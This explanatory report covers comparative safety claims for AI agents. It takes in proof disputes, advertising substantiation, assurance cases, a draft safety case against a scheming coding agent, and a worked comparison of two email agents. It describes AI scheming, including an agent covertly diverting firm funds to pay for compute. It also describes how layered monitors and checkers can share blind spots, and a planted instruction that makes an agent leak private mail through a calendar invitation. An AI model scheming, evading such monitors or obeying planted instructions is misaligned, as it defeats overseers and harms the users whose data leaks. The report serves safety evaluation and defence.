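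Even this report's introduction is broader than it needs to be. It calls for ways "to prove that code is free of bugs" and suggests that formal verification could provide this guarantee, but a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Unlike with the two papers, a reader who takes the introduction too literally can correct that impression by checking the stated property.

### Was the VIPER chip proved correct?

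Engineers argued over the same words almost forty years ago. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research station of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor for safety-critical equipment. In 1987 two of its scientists wrote in a technical article that they had used mathematical methods "to prove that the gate-level realisations conform to this top-level specification". A 1988 advertisement for seminars promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". So the advertisement went little further than the technical literature already had.

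*Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), a review commissioned by NASA, examined how the designers had connected a description of what each instruction does with the final arrangement of logic gates. The designers used two intermediate descriptions, one of the phases of each instruction and one of the chip's main blocks.

| Connection | State of the proof |
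|---|---|
| Instructions to phases | A hand proof failed because the description of the phases contained errors; Avra Cohn of Cambridge University corrected them and completed a computer-checked proof |
| Instructions to blocks | Cohn began a proof but did not finish it |
| Blocks to gates | The designers simulated more than 6,000 input patterns but never proved that these covered every case |

The one complete proof took six months and over a million inference steps, but it was not part of the argument about the gates because nobody connected the phases to the blocks. The top-level specification also left out some safety features, such as halting when the memory fails to respond in time, so even an unbroken chain of proofs would not have covered them.

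Brock and Hunt concluded that "the claims that VIPER has been formally verified are unfounded". They weren't disinterested, since they repeatedly compared VIPER with a processor from Hunt's own verification work. But the gaps they listed are documented, and Cohn had already urged great care in describing the design as "verified". They reported no fault in the chip, accepted that the designers had verified it in the ordinary engineering sense, through extensive simulation and informal checks, and praised the effort.

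In the foreword to the review, the project's leader, John Kershaw, remained confident that the design was correct but conceded that nobody can strictly claim a "proof" of a physical device, because chips wear out and break. Charter Technologies, which sold VIPER products, sued the Ministry over the claims but went into liquidation before a court could rule on what counts as a proof.

The dispute also shows how a citation can omit an important qualification. The full title of Cohn's report on the completed proof is *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor: The First Level*. Cohn states in the abstract that the proof covers only the first two levels of description. Citing the title without its last three words makes the result sound like a proof about the chip itself rather than about two descriptions of it.

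### What "tests prove" commits an advertiser to

Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, a firm needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. If its advertisement specifies a level of support, with a phrase like "tests prove" or "studies show", the firm must have at least that level. Otherwise the Commission decides what counts as reasonable by weighing factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of obtaining evidence and what experts in the field would expect.

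Suppose a vendor advertises that "tests prove our agent can't be hijacked" because 720 attempts to hijack it failed. Those tests don't show that hijacking is impossible, so the vendor has less evidence than it advertised. "Provably secure" is harder to judge because the Commission considers how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand it. Cryptographers might expect a theorem with conditions, while an office manager would expect an agent that nobody can break into.

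The rule applies to advertising, not research papers, but it works as a test for any comparative safety claim. The writer asks what level of evidence the wording implies to readers, and then whether that evidence exists.

### In defence of strong words

Every theorem has conditions, and titles are too short to list them. "Provably" is also accurate within a stated model, because the conclusion follows from the assumptions with certainty. Wu and colleagues place their work in the tradition of the cryptographers Diffie and Hellman, whose field has long used "provable security" for results that rest on explicit assumptions about what attackers can compute. A specialist who reads the paper's title expects assumptions and looks for them.

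Wording that is too weak can also mislead. If every developer wrote only that a defence "helps to reduce risk", buyers couldn't tell an interpreter with a machine-checked proof from a prompt instruction to be careful. Dongol's fence theorem justifies the word "provably" for any agent that meets its conditions, and a vaguer term would understate the result.

This defence works for specialists, but vendors, journalists and buyers repeat titles and abstracts, usually without the definitions. A writer can serve both groups by applying the strong word to the property instead of the product. "Provably keeps permissions from growing" is just as emphatic as "provably secure", and it is true. A short title does little harm if the abstract names the property and the main assumptions. Wu and colleagues mention "explicit system assumptions" in their abstract but don't state them there.

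Precise wording matters even more in a comparison, where readers can mistake a strong word for a ranking. Suppose vendor A calls its agent "provably secure" because of a theorem about payment limits, and vendor B reports that its agent "stopped 98% of attacks" in a test about leaked mail. An office manager who is worried about leaks has learned something only about B's agent, even though A's sounds safer.

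## How can different kinds of evidence be combined into one comparative claim?

A theorem about one agent and a test result for another don't form a comparison until someone explains how each bears on the same claim. Engineers write such explanations as assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, they usually call the document a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Carmakers and hospitals now use them too.

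### Claims, arguments and defeaters

Suppose the office manager's firm claims that its email agent can't send private mail to strangers. Its evidence is that the send function rejects unknown addresses, and its argument is that mail can leave only through that function. A defeater is a fact that would undo a step in the argument. For example, if the agent also has a browser, it could paste the mail into a web form. The evidence would still be true, but the claim would no longer follow from it. Whoever writes the case has to look for defeaters and either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt.

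Test results can't replace the argument. As Feakins and colleagues point out, aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. They complain that safety cases for AI often rest on the developer's failure to find problems at the time of release. They also warn against "paper safety", where people write a safety case to get a system approved rather than to find out what is wrong with it.

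### A coding agent for a robot maker

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case for RobotCorp, an invented firm whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an agent running Gemini 2.5 to write product code. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code.

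The case divides this risk like a budget:

| Source of harm | Allowed probability | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate case |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed |

Scheming here means intentionally and covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with RobotCorp's. The case relies on three defences to stop scheming from causing harm through product code. The model may lack the ability to scheme, code oversight should catch harmful changes before they enter the product, and physical limits on the robot should prevent injuries even if harmful code gets through. Oversight includes several automated checkers, a search for harmful code spread over many small changes, and review by two people.

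Barrett and colleagues conclude only that, once RobotCorp had built the controls and gathered the evidence, someone could make the case that the agent is safe to deploy. They therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work. The draft marks the evidence for every oversight control as "to be gathered". Nobody has tested what share of planted harmful changes the controls catch, and the target for that share is still a placeholder, E. The draft doesn't derive the 1 in 10,000 figure or assess how confident anyone should be in it.

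The draft also assigns the full budget of 1 in 40,000 to the product-code route, which leaves nothing for other routes. A scheming agent could do harm without touching product code, for example by taking money from the firm's finance systems to pay for computing.

Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't scheme, and Barrett and colleagues expect to drop that claim. Barrett had led an outside review of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use.

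The RobotCorp case is an exercise to try out a method, so its gaps are not a serious fault. They are easy to find because the argument shows which evidence each step needs. A vendor's statement that it "tested the agent thoroughly" may have as many gaps, but it gives readers no way to find them.

### How a comparative argument works

A developer who can't show that a system is safe in absolute terms may still be able to show that it is no worse than another. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and proposed a template for such claims. Its core is a condition on the difference in risk:

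Δ ≤ δ, with confidence of at least α

Here Δ is the new system's risk minus the comparator's, δ is the largest acceptable increase, and α is a confidence level such as 95%. The developer also has to show that the tasks, data and conditions match, explain any remaining differences, and justify the choice of comparator. Showing that a new system is no worse than the current one means little if nobody has checked how safe the current one is. Lee and colleagues found that the studies often made comparative claims without establishing how safe the comparator was or setting a numerical limit.

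Lee and colleagues' own worked example shows how easy it is to get the numbers wrong. In a government pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two human reviewers and 2.8% for a human with the AI. Lee and colleagues set the margin δ at 5% and concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI process.

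That margin is larger than the human rate. If it applies to the difference, as the template requires, a process with 7.9% inconsistency would pass as "no worse" than one with 3.0%. Lee and colleagues compared the 5% margin with the AI process's rate of 2.8%, rather than with the difference between the two rates, which is −0.2 percentage points. On 200 bids, that difference is less than half a bid. If the two sets of results are independent, they are compatible with the AI process being up to about 2.6 points worse, which would be nearly double the human rate. Showing that it is at most one point worse would take roughly 3,600 bids per process. Consistency is also a poor proxy for safety, since two reviewers can agree on the wrong supplier.

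For software updates, Lee and colleagues suggest arguing that the new version shows "no statistically significant degradation". A developer could meet that condition by running too small a test, so the condition with the margin is better. Even with a margin, small losses can add up across updates. If each of ten updates is half a point worse than the version before it, the last is five points worse than the original, so developers should also compare each version with a fixed reference.

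### What two separate safety cases leave out

RobotCorp could hardly use DeepMind's case even as a starting point. DeepMind's claim covered only "severe harm" from use inside Google, under Google's own oversight. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", and the reviewers took it to include losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. With differences this large, both cases could be sound and we still might not know which system is safer.

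A comparative case therefore needs a single threat model. For two email agents, that means the same attackers, with the same knowledge and number of attempts, and the same definition of a leak. The configurations also have to match. Two products should be compared using the buyer's own settings, and two designs using the same model and tools. DeepMind's reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, memory and tools, which is too vague for a comparison.

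The writer then lists every difference between the systems and argues that each one lowers the risk, leaves it unchanged, or raises it by no more than the margin allows. Suppose agent A has a better monitor than agent B but also has long-term memory, which B lacks. A case that discusses only the monitor has an obvious defeater, because a planted instruction could survive in A's memory.

In one way a comparison is easier than a full safety case. If both agents use the same mail server in the same way, the firm doesn't need to know how often the server fails, because its failures affect both agents alike.

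### Why the evidence can't simply be added up

Theorems, tests and red-team logs support different kinds of claim, so scoring each one and adding up the points would give a meaningless total. If the claim is that an agent *can't* leak, one reproduced attack disproves it, no matter how many tests the agent has passed.

The likelihood ratios Kaur uses put clean tests and failed campaigns on a common scale, but a buyer can multiply them only if the results are independent. Suppose a clean test and a failed red-team campaign would each halve the odds that an agent is unsafe. If they are independent, together they cut the odds to a quarter of their original value. But if the testers built the test suite from the red team's attacks, the campaign largely repeats the test, and the odds stay close to half their original value.

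*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an attempt at this kind of weighing. The reviewers decided not to publish numbers because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The main disputes were also about whether the tests measured the right thing, which arithmetic could not settle. The reviewers instead used verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and found the exercise more useful than its results.

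Layers of protection raise the same problem. If a monitor and a human reviewer both check an agent's messages, then

P(both miss an attack) = P(monitor misses it) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the monitor did)

If the monitor and the reviewer each miss 1 attack in 100 and their misses are unrelated, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. If the reviewer misses half of what the monitor misses, 1 in 200 does. RobotCorp's automated checkers count as separate layers only if they miss different things. Barrett and colleagues point out that if the coding agent helped write the checkers, they may all share its blind spots. In their draft, they therefore exclude any tool the agent worked on from their count of RobotCorp's different checkers.

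Different kinds of evidence help most when one supports an assumption that another needs. For example, a proof about a monitor assumes that every message passes through it. An inspector can check this by examining the installed permissions, and a tester can look for a route that the inspector missed. But if the proof, inspection and test all rely on the same list of tools that can send data out, and that list omits a tool, all three will miss leaks through it. Their agreement would then reflect the shared list rather than independent confirmation. Before treating two pieces of evidence as independent, a buyer should ask whether a single mistake could make both misleading.

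### Two email agents, worked through

In an invented example, the office manager's firm is choosing between agents A and B. It worries that private mail could reach strangers, or contacts who shouldn't see it, such as a supplier who wants to know a rival's price. Attackers know how both agents work and can send as many emails as they like, but they can't change the firm's settings. Before seeing any results, the firm decides that "as safe as" means within one percentage point. Both agents complete about nine in ten of the same 400 ordinary tasks, so neither is safe merely because it does nothing.

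A's vendor has proved a property of its monitor but has run few tests. B's vendor has no proof but has a large test suite and a long red-team log. The bounds below are at 95% confidence and assume independent scenarios.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports by itself |
|---|---|
| A: proof about the monitor | The send function never sends mail to anyone outside the contacts, as long as attackers can't add contacts |
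| A: inspection of the installed agent | The inspector found no other tool that can send data out |
| A: no leaks in 60 tests aimed at contacts | A leaks to contacts in less than 4.9% of such scenarios |
| B: 6 leaks in 1,500 tests aimed at strangers | B leaks to strangers in about 0.4% of such scenarios |
| B: no leaks in 1,500 tests aimed at contacts | B leaks to contacts in less than 0.2% of such scenarios |
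| B: ten week-long red-team campaigns; four got mail to a stranger, none to a contact | B can leak to strangers, and a skilled team has a fair chance of making it do so within a week |

The evidence about leaks to strangers is easy to combine. The proof and the inspection imply that A can't leak to strangers, and the log shows that B can. A is therefore safer against such leaks, however low B's failure rate is.

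Neither agent has a recorded leak to contacts. B's record is much longer, but that doesn't show that B is safer. Because B's leak rate can't be below zero, A's rate on scenarios like these is at most 4.9 points higher than B's. That limit is larger than the firm's margin of one point.

The strongest claim the combined evidence supports is this: "In the versions examined, A is safer than B against leaks to strangers, provided that A can send data out only through its monitor. On fixed tests of leaks to contacts, A is at most 4.9 points worse than B, and we don't know which is better." Buyers can act on this claim. A firm that is mostly worried about strangers can choose A now, while one that doesn't trust its suppliers should ask for more tests.

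A would need 239 more clean tests aimed at contacts, 299 in total, to bring its bound down to 1%. The firm could then call A as safe as B on those scenarios without testing B again. But the firm's threat model includes attackers who know the design, and fixed tests provide little evidence about such attacks, so A should also face red teams like those B has faced.

Now suppose a tester finds that A's calendar tool can email invitations to anyone, and that a planted instruction made A put private text in one. The theorem about the send function is still true, but the inspector was wrong, and the conclusion that A can't leak to strangers depended on both. Nobody has measured how often A leaks this way, so the firm has a failure rate only for B and can no longer say which of the two is safer. If A's vendor routes invitations through the monitor and extends the proof to cover them, the firm will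 need to have the new version inspected.

One more leak to a stranger in B's test suite would raise the rate only from 0.40% to 0.47%. One leak to a contact in A's 60 tests would raise A's bound from 4.9% to 7.7%. The calendar leak matters far more than either because the conclusion about strangers depended on there being no such leak.

### Who produced the evidence

A developer that writes its own safety case has reasons to want it to succeed, and even an honest developer can overlook the same problem when writing the case and when checking it. DeepMind's case assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Its reviewers, six people working about one day a week for three months, challenged this by citing CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to be stealthy.

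A paid outside tester is an improvement, but the vendor may still decide what to test and which results to publish. An independent body that makes both decisions is better, especially for comparisons, where a vendor gains when its own agent succeeds and when its rival's fails.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) go further and recommend that outside experts write "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This is a fair point about the history, but it doesn't show that arguing the other side is useless. DeepMind's reviewers wrote three such counter-cases and recommend the practice. In a comparison, the rival vendor is an obvious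 candidate to write one, because B's vendor would have a strong incentive to find problems like A's calendar tool.

Pre-registration limits what a biased party can do with its results. The tester publishes the harms, scenarios, margin and stopping rule before running any tests. Without it, a vendor could compare two equally safe agents on 20 unrelated harms and report only those on which its own agent looks significantly better. If each comparison has a 5% risk of producing such a false positive, the vendor has a 64% chance of finding at least one.

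### When the evidence expires

RobotCorp's claim applies to one combination of model, scaffold and permissions. If any of them changes, the agent may still propose code changes but can't merge them until it passes the checks again. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring systems continuously and withdrawing a system's certificate as soon as new evidence invalidates its safety case. A comparison needs such a rule for both systems, so that it expires when either changes.

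Different changes to an agent invalidate different kinds of evidence. If both vendors switch to a new language model, B's 3,000 test results and red-team log will be out of date, as will A's 60 tests. A's proof will still hold if it made no assumptions about the model. If A gains a new tool, its inspection has to be redone. A buyer who expects monthly model updates therefore has a good reason to value A's kind of evidence. A comparative case should state which changes would invalidate each piece of evidence.

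### Is there an official standard?

The European Union has official rules for calling one AI *model* as safe as another. They are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*, sets conditions for treating a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model:

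- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the risk in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
- The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment.

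These rules include much of what a comparative case needs, such as an argument about the differences, but they do not suit the email agent well. They concern large-scale risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and they treat lower capability as a sign of safety, whereas a less capable agent may be easier to hijack. A reference model can also qualify without a full assessment if it was on the market before the chapter appeared, the developer knows it well, and the developer has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

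The Code normally requires independent outside evaluators to test a model, but it waives this requirement for a model with "similarly safe or safer" status. A developer's comparison of a new model with one of its own older models can therefore remove the need for outside testing.

CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST says its security evaluations are meant to inform "consumer comparison", among other things. These evaluations could give buyers shared tests, but none of the three parts is a standard for comparative safety claims. The initiative doesn't set the margin, threat model or amount of evidence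 a vendor needs to claim that its agent is safer than a rival's.
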